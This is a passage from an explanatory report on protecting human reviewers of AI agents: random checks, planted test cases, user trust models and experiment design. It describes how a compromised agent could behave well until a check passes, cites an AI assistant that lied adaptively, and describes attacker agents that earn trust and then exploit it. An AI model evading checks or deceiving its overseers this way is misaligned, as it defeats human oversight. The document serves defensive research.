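| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% |

If a check catches 50% of attacks instead of 25%, a reviewer needs half as many checks to stop the same share of attacks, which saves time only if the better check takes less than twice as long. In Hossain and colleagues' approval study, showing people an action's consequences instead of a short description raised the share of unsafe requests they rejected from 45% to about 76%, but roughly doubled the time per decision. To stop 20% of unsafe requests, a reviewer would spend about 12 minutes per 100 requests with the short description and 15 minutes with the consequences. But showing the consequences would interrupt her 26 times instead of 44, and each check would be much more likely to stop an attack.

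In the game, an attacker who is caught loses something. If that loss is zero, the threshold becomes 4 / (4 + 0), or 100%. Someone who hides malicious text in thousands of web pages loses almost nothing when one attempt fails. With a 20% chance of being caught on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Random checks would still stop some of these attacks, but they wouldn't deter the attackers. A company can increase the attacker's loss a little by blocking the account or source behind a failed attempt, so that the next attempt needs new preparation.

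The model is also a poor guide when one action could be catastrophic. If the attacker stood to gain 400 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 96%. Even where a 20% chance of getting caught deters most attackers, the company has an 80% chance of losing its only backup to an attacker who tries anyway. Someone should check every such action.

### Committing to a random schedule

A reviewer who can't check everything also has to choose what to check. Security games model this choice. The defender commits to a schedule, then the attacker watches it for a while and picks a target. The attacker can learn how often guards visit each place, but not whether they will be there on a particular day. According to *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021), such models have been used to schedule dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the city's metro and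 Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check either payments or data exports each day, but not both, and she stops any attack on the one she checks. The attacker gains 4 from a successful attack on payments, 2 from a successful attack on exports, and nothing from a failed attack.

| Schedule | Attacker's best target | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always check payments | Exports | 2 |
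| Toss a coin each day | Payments | 2 |
| Check payments with a probability of two thirds | Either one | 1.33 |
| Payments, payments, exports, in a fixed rotation | Payments on every third day | 4 |

The fixed rotation checks payments as often as the two-thirds schedule, but an attacker who has learned the rotation can gain three times as much.

The two-thirds schedule works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, so the company can publish them and keep only each day's draw secret. If the attacker is a compromised agent, the system should make the draw after the agent has fixed the details of its action, because an agent that knew a check was coming could behave well until the check had passed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in one class of security games, the best schedule to commit to in public is also a sound choice against an attacker who hasn't seen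 it, so the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone has been watching.

### When attackers misjudge the odds

Real attackers don't calculate perfectly, and some security games take this into account. The best-known field example is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which predicts where poachers will strike and plans ranger patrols. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) describes how PAWS's models of poachers moved from a formula for imperfect choice to machine learning, and reports field tests in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China. In one test, which the PAWS team describes in *AI for Social Impact* (2020), rangers spent eight months visiting 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low threat.

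Those tests mainly support the predictions of where poachers go. Evidence that patrols deter poachers came later, from an analysis of real poaching data in *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020). More patrols in an area reduced poaching there in the following period, but poachers moved to neighbouring areas. An attacker who meets more checks on payments might similarly switch to refunds or changes to suppliers' bank details, so a company should raise the checking rate for related actions together.

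Experiments with human attackers have found other patterns. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023), 94 people played a poacher in 100-round games. They were more likely to return to a site if they had escaped from it, even with nothing, than if they had been caught there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes an earlier experiment in which human attackers saw only a little of the defender's behaviour. The defence schedules that worked best allowed for anchoring, which here means the tendency to start by assuming that all the defender's options are equally likely.

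People also tend to overestimate small probabilities. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, use this tendency to plan police patrols against opportunistic criminals, in simulations based on real data. They model it with a standard formula from psychology:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the true probability and w(p) is how large it feels. With γ = 0.6, the value in one of their examples, a 20% chance feels like 26% and an 80% chance feels like 60%. An attacker who judged the odds this way in the inspection game would stop once the chance of getting caught reached about 9%, instead of 20%.

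Checking less for that reason would be risky, because an attacker who uses software to choose targets or has measured the odds over many attempts may not share the bias. It is safer to keep checking at the rate that would deter a rational attacker and use these models to direct any spare checks to the places where people seem most likely to attack.

### When the defender's own people get tired

Far less research covers the opposite case, in which the checkers have limited attention. Planners can often assume that each patrol visit is equally effective, but a person who checks more may check less well. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined increasingly fast.

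In an invented example, a reviewer who checks a quarter of all actions catches 70% of the attacks among those she checks, but her catch rate falls as she checks more.

| Share of actions she checks | Attacks caught per check | Overall chance of catching an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Checking everything gives the worst protection in the table, and it would not deter the attacker in the inspection game. Anthropic's testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands after many requests. No one has fully measured how this share changes with the number of requests for people supervising AI agents, so a company would have to estimate it for its own staff, most obviously by testing them.

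### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known error or threat that the defender inserts into ordinary work to see whether people catch it. Airports have the most experience with them. Their X-ray systems add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, record whether the screener responds, and immediately reveal whether the threat was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million planted images of threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so their results on planted images partly reflected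 their ability to detect real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for planted images. The paper cites earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

Judging one person takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images were enough for a rough comparison between screeners. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard that took 214 images on average. The number needed rose over the four years as screeners caught more of the images, because the scores bunched near the top. Someone who handles 20 approval requests a day, 3% of them planted, would need 357 working days to see 214 tests. A company could learn much sooner how a whole team performs or which type of attack it misses, and those results are also more useful for redesigning the checks.

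Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it. People often miss things they rarely see, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets would help. Students searched screens of letters for rare targets. In an experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. However, the students had to do 50 extra searches on top of 150 ordinary ones. In two other experiments, students also took 6% to 8% longer to decide that a screen had no target.

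The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students found more real Ts but no more real Os. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often. A company that plants only fake invoices could therefore train its staff to find fake invoices and leave them no better at spotting leaked data. An attacker who learned what the tests looked like could make an attack look different. The company should vary its tests and base some of them on recent incidents.

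*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a mixed team in a simulated surveillance mission. Ground robots took images, an AI classified them and a human analyst handled uncertain cases. An attacker could compromise any member of the team. The command centre kept a trust score for each member, based mainly on how often its answers matched the others'. When a score fell below 0.3, the centre issued a bait task with a known answer, such as an image it had already verified. A member that passed regained full trust. After a failure, the centre reinstalled the robot's software, retrained the AI or replaced the analyst.

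Wan and colleagues give three different figures for DASH's mission success under the heaviest attack: about 80% in the summary, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion. Success fell below 10% in a system with no defences. Comparing DASH with that system exaggerates the value of its baits, because DASH also shared information between members and had other defences. A fairer comparison is DASH with and without baits. When the researchers made every member easier to compromise, success stayed above 80% with baits and fell to about 60% without them. They put DASH's operating overhead at 20–30%.

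All these results came from simulations with simulated analysts, so they don't show whether people would recognise a bait or resent it. The trust rule also reacts slowly. Ignoring a small decay over time, an analyst who had matched the team on 90 tasks could get the next 233 wrong before the score fell below 0.3. Baits issued at random would give a compromised analyst less time.

Replacing someone after one failed bait would also punish many honest people. Suppose 100 analysts receive a bait. Ten are compromised and always fail, while the 90 honest ones fail 21% of the time, as the airport screeners did in covert tests. About 19 honest analysts would fail along with the 10 compromised ones, so roughly two thirds of those replaced would be honest. Requiring two failures would reduce that share to about 28%, if honest mistakes are independent of each other.

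Regulators have begun to recommend planted tests for people who supervise automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, includes them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), provided that they do not harm operators' performance or affect the people whose cases are under review. The checklist also suggests rotating operators between tasks, sampling perhaps 10% of decision logs and having two people independently review high-stakes decisions. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information, presumably to test whether they keep to their own judgment.

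Tests like these can damage the trust they depend on. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to flag anything doubtful. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, so a screener who stopped more bags would have appeared to perform better. A company should therefore also plant unusual but harmless requests and count how many people reject.

Planted errors can also make the AI seem less reliable than it is. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the company plants errors in another 3%, users will see four times as many errors as the AI makes. Revealing each test right after the decision corrects that impression, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted threat. At their airport, screeners had to examine the bag again after the planted image disappeared. An approval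 system could similarly remove the planted error and ask for a new decision on the real request. It should also prevent a planted action from running if someone approves it.

### The user model as a target

Planted tests produce a record of who misses what, and adaptive defences collect even more. A user model might show that a doctor accepts nearly everything after 4 p.m. and rarely opens the original scan. That would help the hospital time a warning, but it would also help an attacker time an error. Attackers can already build a model of someone's trust by watching their decisions, but stealing an existing one would be easier. Huang and Zhu describe attackers who build a "behavioral baseline" of a target before they strike, and they argue that security should cover the confidentiality of people's mental processes. They also propose feeding data from eye trackers, brain-activity sensors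 and other devices into adaptive defences, which would make a stolen record far more revealing.

Data about users is easiest to protect if the system never keeps it. The running-average model of trust needs only the latest value, and Guo and Yang's tally needs only two totals and a few settings for each person. A system that uses either can update its numbers after each case and delete the history. Models that learn from a person's full sequence of decisions may predict better, but they require keeping more data that could be stolen. A designer should have to show that the better predictions prevent enough errors to justify keeping the extra data.

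These are reasonable starting points for a hospital or company:

| Data | What to keep | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust estimate | The current value or totals | A separate service that the AI adviser or agent can't read | Until the user resets it or leaves |
| Planted tests | Team results by type of attack, and individual counts only if someone will use them for training | With the staff who run the tests, not line managers | Until the next review |
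| Approval log | The action, the decision and the evidence shown | A restricted audit system, apart from the trust estimates | A fixed period that covers likely investigations |
| Gaze, pulse and similar signals | At most, whether the person seems overloaded | The person's own device | Until the end of the session |

Keeping the user model away from the agent matters because an attacker who has compromised the agent can read whatever the agent can. Encrypting the user model doesn't help if the agent holds the key.

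The defence's behaviour can also reveal its model of the user. If a warning appears only when estimated trust is above 8, anyone who sees the warning knows that trust is high. Suppose instead that the system shows a warning 80% of the time when trust is high and 20% of the time otherwise. An attacker who thought the two equally likely would be only 80% sure that trust was high after seeing one warning. This randomness can hide a passing state of mind, but it gives little protection to a stable habit, because the attacker can combine evidence from many cases. If trust stayed high for ten cases and eight of them brought warnings, the attacker would be almost certain. The system would also have failed to warn the user in two cases where a warning was needed.

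Users should know that the system estimates their trust, what data it uses, who can see the estimate, and that some cases are tests. They should also be able to see the estimate and correct it. The system can disclose the average rate of random checks for the same reason that the defender in a security game can publish its schedule, as long as the timing of each check stays secret. Restricting managers' access to the estimates also matters, because a trust score would give managers who discourage overrides another way to pressure staff. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that people can oversee a system only if they don't fear the consequences of overriding it. It describes Polish employment offices where some local managers discouraged or banned staff from overruling an algorithm that sorted job seekers.

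### Whether adapting to people's biases is manipulation

There is an ethical objection to the whole approach. A defence that learns when a doctor is suggestible, and chooses its message accordingly, uses her weaknesses to change her decision, just as an attacker does. The designer means well but may be wrong about the correct diagnosis, and a company that owns such a model could later use it to sell something.

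Using a person's known weaknesses to protect them is arguably not manipulation if they are told about it and can control it. Someone might put an alarm clock across the room because they know they would otherwise turn it off and stay in bed, and few people would call that manipulation. Similarly, a doctor who knows that she stops checking an AI's advice when she is tired might choose a system that slows her down at those times.

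This reply is convincing for some interventions and weak for others. One test is whether the intervention would still work if the user knew exactly why it had appeared. A message such as "You have accepted 30 answers without opening a scan, so here is this patient's scan" passes easily, because it states why it appeared and gives the doctor something to judge. The supporting explanations in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments are harder to defend, because they gave reasons for the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and a user who knew that would have good reason to ignore them. Pauses, original records and balanced arguments are therefore easier to justify than one-sided persuasion, even when the persuasion improves average accuracy.

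Users also have to notice the disclosure. Few HAT-Lab users confirmed having noticed the opening disclaimer, so a paragraph in the terms of use is unlikely to inform many users. Consent is even weaker at work, where employees may not feel free to refuse.

Letting users turn off checks creates a security problem, because the people who most need the checks may be the first to turn them off. A sensible compromise is to let users turn off personalisation but not the checks. The system would delete the trust estimate of anyone who opts out, but they would still get the same warnings and random checks as everyone else. The agent should also be unable to change this setting, in case the agent is compromised.

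The law may come to treat some of these choices as significant decisions. According to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK regulator's examples of decisions that affect behaviour include recommendations that "nudge" teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. That nudge is harmful, so the example doesn't settle how the rules would apply to a warning that protects a doctor from a false diagnosis. A hospital that adapts warnings to individual doctors should still record why it does so and what each doctor agreed to.

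## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to people

A hospital that gives its doctors warnings, easier checks and random audits still doesn't know whether these defences would protect patients during an attack. To find out, it has to test them on people, with an attacker and several comparison groups. It needs the comparison groups because a single result, such as 14 wrong diagnoses in 100 cases, could be due to the doctors, the AI, the attack or the defences.

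### Six steps

| Step | What the hospital does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the threat model | Writes down the attacker's goal, channel, knowledge and ability to adapt, and what counts as harm | Nothing yet, but the team can't later pick whichever measure looks best |
| 2. Test each alone | Doctors work without the AI, and the AI without doctors, on the same cases | Whether working together helps at all |
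| 3. Test the pair | Doctors use the AI with no attack | The ordinary errors to subtract from later results |
| 4. Add a fixed attack | Everyone faces the same attack | The harm the attack does without a defence |
| 5. Add the defence | Doctors use it with the fixed attack, and also with no attack | What the defence prevents, and what it costs on honest cases |
| 6. Let the attacker adapt | The attacker learns, both with and without the defence in place | How much of the benefit survives |

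The unaided groups matter because an attack can have opposite effects on different people. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors working alone diagnosed 74% of cases correctly, and laypeople working alone answered 67% of science questions correctly. The well-calibrated AI was right 71% of the time in both tasks. If an attack made people stop using it, the laypeople would lose an adviser more accurate than they were, while the doctors would lose one that was slightly less accurate than they were.

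Suppose the hospital runs the last four steps and counts wrong diagnoses per 100 cases. These numbers are invented:

| | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| With the defence | 11 | 14 | 21 |

Against a baseline of 10 errors, the fixed attack adds 12 without the defence and 4 with it, so the defence seems to remove two thirds of the harm. The adaptive attacker adds 15 without the defence and 11 with it, so the defence removes only about a quarter of the harm.

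The defence also causes one extra error per 100 cases when nobody attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth having against the adaptive attacker only if attacks are under way more than a fifth of the time. A hospital that tested only the fixed attack would have put that threshold at a ninth. The hospital should subtract the same baseline of 10 errors from both rows, because subtracting 11 from the second row would hide the extra error the defence causes.

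For the last step, the attackers should know how the defence works, but not the outcome of any random draws. They can practise on one group of people, but the hospital should test their best attack on a new group, because the attack that scored highest of 20 on the first group probably owes part of its score to luck.

Some attackers also adapt during a session. The assistant built by Musaffar and colleagues, for example, chose in each round whether to lie. The attacker can be a person too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) paired decision-makers with either a language model or a live human persuader, and called both "an advisor". People who found no human partner within three minutes moved to the language-model group and made up 66 of its 141 decision-makers. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than their adviser. A team that uses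 live attackers can avoid this by assigning people to groups only once a partner is available.

Testing only against a fixed attacker can make a harmful defence look good. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested networks of AI agents that scored one another's trustworthiness during a warm-up and then froze the scores. The frozen scores greatly reduced the success of a fixed attacker. An adaptive attacker, however, gave correct answers during the warm-up and then exploited its good reputation. Its success rate reached between 61% and 95% on four of the models, well above the rate with no defence. Updating the scores occasionally after the warm-up restored much of the protection.

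### How far experiments on people have gone

There appears to be no published experiment that tests an adaptive defence against an adaptive attacker on people, although one may exist in a neighbouring field, such as fraud prevention, under other terms. The closest studies each lack a part:

| Study | Defence | Attacker | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Adapts to stated trust | None | People |
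| Li and colleagues | Disclaimer, reminder or alert | Fixed | People |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Warns when a monitor detects manipulation | Fixed plan | People |
| Musaffar and colleagues | None | Adapts to the team | People |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | Updates trust scores | Adapts to the defence | AI agents |

The trivia game that Musaffar and colleagues designed would be a good starting point. Some teams would play with a warning system and some without, and the attacker would learn separately against each group. Other teams would play all 25 rounds with no attack, some with warnings and some without, to provide the comparison group that the original experiment lacked.

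### What to measure

The main measure should be the final harm over the whole sequence of tasks, minus the harm in the same sequence without an attack. Suppose a doctor catches a manipulated diagnosis, loses faith in the AI and then rejects three correct diagnoses. Counting only the harmful actions that the attacker proposed and she completed would miss the three patients who now have the wrong diagnosis. Without the subtraction, ordinary mistakes can look like damage from an attack, as in the timing simulation.

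The other measures help to explain the result, but each of them misses something.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions completed | Damage to later decisions |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | How serious each mistake was |
| Noticing something odd | People who notice and carry on, and people who resist without noticing |
| Correctly identifying the attack | People who refuse a bad action without knowing why it is bad |
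| Stated trust | Whether people act on it |
| Time taken | Whether people spent the extra time on useful checks |
| Help lost on honest tasks | Any protection during an attack |

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring harm, even when researchers compare the answers carefully, as with the trust miscalibration gap. Researchers also need to measure how often people report something odd on honest tasks. If that rate is 15%, a rate of 20% under attack suggests that few people noticed the attack.

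Studies also define over-reliance in different ways. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *From Text to Trust* (2025) counts every case where the AI was wrong and the person's final decision matched it. Suppose a doctor uses an AI that is wrong in 100 cases. In 20 of them, she would have made the same mistake alone. In the other 80, her first answer differs from the AI's, and she switches to the AI's answer in 16. Over-reliance is 20% by the first definition (16 of 80) and 36% by the second (36 of 100). If a defence halved the switching, the first figure would fall to 10% and the second only to 28%.

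*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. A doctor who first chooses a dose of 10 mg, sees the AI recommend 20 mg and settles on 14 mg has a weight of advice of 0.4.

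All the measures that use a first answer require people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so it gives every group a mild defence, including the group that is supposed to have none. A hospital whose doctors normally see the AI's answer at once should therefore measure unaided accuracy in a separate group. It can then still count how many patients got the wrong diagnosis, though it can't tell which doctors changed their minds.

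### How many people a test needs

To compare two groups by the share of people who do something, a standard estimate of the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which limits how often the test finds a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

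HAT-Lab's results offer realistic rates to plan with: 8.6% of attacks noticed with a disclaimer, 20% with a reminder and 25% with an alert.

| True rates | People needed per group | Power with 60 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% and 20% | About 150 | 44% |
| 8.6% and 25% | About 80 | 69% |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,100 | 10% |

With 60 people per group and one task each, a test would miss the real difference between the reminder and the alert nine times in ten, so failing to find one would be almost no evidence about which is better. A significant result would exaggerate the difference, because only an observed gap of about 15 points or more, three times the true gap, would reach significance. A new warning tested on 60 people would need a true rate of about 43% to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement on a rate of 20%.

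HAT-Lab's participants did three tasks each, so 60 people produced 180 results. But three results from one person give less information than one result from each of three people, since someone who is suspicious in one task is likely to be suspicious in the next. Across all the groups, participants noticed attacks in about 128 of 909 tasks. If noticing one attack were unrelated to noticing another, about 107 of the 303 people would have noticed at least one. Only 85 did, because some people noticed several.

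The usual correction multiplies the number of results needed by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. The HAT-Lab figures suggest a ρ of roughly 0.3, which makes the multiplier 1.6. The 180 results are then worth about 112 independent ones. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 590 people per group with three tasks each, and telling 8.6% from 20% would take about 80.

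This correction still treats the scenarios as interchangeable. If an alert helps greatly with web searches and hardly at all with email, its average effect depends on the mix of scenarios, and recruiting more people won't change that. A team that wants to generalise to new tasks needs more scenarios and an analysis that allows for differences between scenarios as well as between people. The order of the tasks also matters, because someone who catches an attack in the first may check the second much more carefully.

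Researchers can simulate a design this complicated by generating thousands of artificial data sets with the effect they expect, running the planned analysis on each and counting how often it detects the effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used a simulation based on pilot data to set its target of 50 decision-makers per condition. A hospital should run its simulation before it recruits anyone, using the smallest effect that would change its decision rather than the largest one it hopes for.

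### Making a study resemble real work

People who know that a study is about attacks will look for them. Li and colleagues used a tutorial that encouraged participants to focus on their tasks as usual, and asked them about anything odd only afterwards. Even a neutral question can put people on guard if it comes before the last task. But participants who know nothing about attacks would also be unrealistic, since most hospital staff have had some security training. A hospital could tell one group that attacks are possible and tell another nothing specific, then measure how much the warning changes the results.

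Attacks are also far more common in studies than in real use. Every HAT-Lab task contained one, and three quarters of the AI's answers in the study of adversarial explanations were wrong. Matching real conditions would be impractical, because if attackers tampered with 1 in 1,000 tasks, a group would need 150,000 tasks to contain 150 attacks. One compromise is to give each person 40 honest tasks and one attack near the end, which takes 6,150 tasks for 150 people. Each person then contributes a single result, so the correlation between a person's tasks no longer matters.

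At HAT-Lab's pace of seven or eight minutes per task, 41 tasks would take about five hours, so this design suits quick decisions such as approval requests. It also can't test an attacker who spaces out several attacks to let trust recover between them. Testing this needs longer sequences and an analysis that treats each person's whole sequence as one result.

Online participants have little to lose. Srinivasan and Thomason paid doctors $2 plus ten cents for each correct final decision, so a wrong diagnosis cost them ten cents and harmed no patient. HAT-Lab paid €9 an hour. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check, but less time because other patients are waiting. Both studies accepted only workers whose earlier clients had approved at least 98% or 99% of their work, which may have selected unusually careful people. Larger bonuses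 would help a little, but testing staff on copies of their own work would help more, because they would know what a normal case looks like and what consequences a mistake would have.

Short studies can't show whether people will still read a warning in its third month. Li and colleagues suggest following people inside organisations for weeks or months. A defence that passes the six steps in a laboratory should therefore go through a longer trial at work. The trial should randomly assign some staff to the old system and plant harmless cases in both groups' work. If the defence's advantage shrinks every month, the laboratory result came mostly from the defence being new.

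### Debriefing and limits on harm

These experiments usually have to deceive people. Li and colleagues had approval from their institution's ethics board, told participants they could withdraw, and afterwards revealed the attacks and explained their purpose. Participants worked in isolated workspaces with a simulated inbox, so any private data an agent stole was invented.

Debriefing also has to undo the study's effects on participants. Missing an attack often left HAT-Lab's participants more trusting, so without a debriefing some of them would have left the study easier to fool. A good debriefing shows each person the exact output that was false and corrects any medical or financial claim they might remember and use. It should also let them withdraw their data now that they know what the study was about.

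An attacker that learns needs tighter limits than a fixed one, because nobody can read its messages in advance. The team can restrict it to false claims within the task, bar it from using personal details or threats, and have someone watch the session who can stop it. Medical tests can use invented patients, as Srinivasan and Thomason's did. When employees are tested at work, their managers should not see who failed.

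In a workplace, staff who have been debriefed may warn colleagues who have yet to take part. The team can debrief everyone together on the last day, if the delay harms nobody, or use different attacks for later groups.

Someone could also misuse the trained attacker. Musaffar and colleagues published the details of theirs, arguing that it would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory because it needs prompt feedback on who was right, which real work seldom provides. Their argument would be weaker for an attack on approval requests, where the attacker may get immediate feedback on whether the person clicked "allow".

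### Simulated users and recorded sessions

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. The simplest is a set of equations that models a person's behaviour. This can show whether a defence works if people behave as the equations describe, but it cannot reveal attacks that exploit habits the equations leave out.

A language model that plays the user can at least respond to what the attacker writes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They rated similarity to people from 0 to 100 by combining six scores, which covered how users wrote, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when different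 groups of people were compared with one another.

The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course without complaint, where people would push back. They also rated the agent more highly than people did. These faults are damaging in a test of a defence that is supposed to encourage people to object to an agent's mistakes. Newer models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The study's behavioural scores also compare averages across users. An attacker who adapts to individuals exploits the differences between people, which a simulator could get wrong even if its averages were perfect.

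The choice of simulator can affect a test's result more than the choice of defence does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user, almost twice the gap between HAT-Lab's reminder and its alert. The study, which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A defence tuned on simulated users could therefore protect some groups less well than others without anyone noticing.

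*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reliance. It compares language models playing the user with people in an earlier study, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject. One small model, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on it 66% to 93% of the time, and another never relied on the AI.

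The best of the models, Mistral Small, was still wrong by an average of 22.5 points. Its average error in predicting how reliance differed between subjects was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference. Wang and Hu tested only small and medium-sized open models, so larger models might do better. They also had to reconstruct part of the original design. None of these comparisons included an attacker.

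Attacks raise a further problem because models and people fall for different things. A model can read hidden text that no person would see, but it will always process a warning that a tired person might skip. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which may be good enough for drafting permissions. That accuracy is weak evidence that the system can predict the rare occasions when someone approves something dangerous.

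Recorded sessions show how real people behaved and are well suited to measuring how often a detector raises false alarms. Musaffar and colleagues could replay their games to language models because their attacker based its decisions on who had been right, not on how anyone had divided the points. Most defences would break that condition. Once a warning makes a doctor reject an answer, the recording can't show what she would have done next or how the attacker would have responded.

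Substitutes are therefore best for finding faults early. A team can use them to discard broken warnings and weak attacks, then spend its budget for live participants on testing the few that remain.

### What could count as a guarantee

No number of experiments can prove that a defence will always work. If 300 attacks all fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate of attacks from the same source is about 1%. That limit does not apply to attacks from a different source, which an adaptive attacker looks for.

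Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a certain property in every situation its model covers. For example, they can prove that a program blocks every email to an outside address, whatever the user clicks. This guarantee holds even if an attacker has fooled the user, as long as the program matches the model used in the proof.

A guarantee about people has to be probabilistic, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose that each of two reviewers rejects 70% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of harmful requests will get past both, but if the same convincing explanation fools them on the same requests, 30% will. An attacker will try to make both reviewers fail on the same requests.

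The US defence research agency DARPA is trying to go further. Its *Intrinsic Cognitive Security* describes a 36-month programme on mixed reality, in which headsets combine virtual objects with the real world. An attacker might flood a soldier's display with information to cause motion sickness, or place real objects to set off false alarms. DARPA's core hypothesis is that researchers can extend formal methods with "cognitive guarantees". In the first phase, researchers are to prove these guarantees using models of how people think and behave. In the second, they are to test whether the guarantees are useful in prototypes.

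This research has substantial funding but few published results. Virginia Tech (2025) reported $8.1 million for one team, which had not yet run its experiments on users, and George Washington University's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* reported $9 million for another. DARPA's programme page lists no results, and no published paper appears to prove a guarantee about human behaviour and then test it under attack.

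The clearest published example is *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues, 2025). It combines four earlier studies, in which 120 participants answered a total of 1,152 questions about whether they remembered an object they had passed while wearing a headset. The researchers wanted to predict which objects people would miss, so that a display could highlight them during an attack. Their model explained about a quarter of the variation in recall. Its strongest predictor was whether participants knew that a memory test was coming, but they knew this only in the fourth study, so the predictor mostly distinguished that study from the other three.

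Prediction failed in the fourth study, in which the researchers had made the navigation arrows lag and jump. This was the closest any of the four studies came to an attack. Participants forgot 63% of the objects, and the three methods the researchers compared were right 58% to 65% of the time, about as often as always guessing "forgotten". Dirksen and colleagues present the model as a step towards guarantees and do not claim to have proved one.

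Other researchers are building tools for such tests. *CAESAR* (2026) presents a shared mixed-reality system for studying attacks during search-and-rescue training. In *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025), people working together through headsets were worse at recognising attacks specific to mixed reality, such as invisible barriers around virtual objects, than attacks borrowed from ordinary computing, such as redirected clicks. A model of users based on ordinary screens could therefore overestimate how well people wearing headsets recognise attacks.

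A proof about people would also need a model of the mind that software can check. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes earlier work that translated models written in ACT-R, a computational theory of thinking, into a form whose behaviour can be searched exhaustively. Such a search can confirm that a model follows its psychological theory, but only experiments can show whether people do. For now, designers can get the firmest guarantees by limiting what a mistaken approval can do. They should treat any figure for how often people make mistakes as an estimate, and expect attackers to try to raise the actual rate.

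### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

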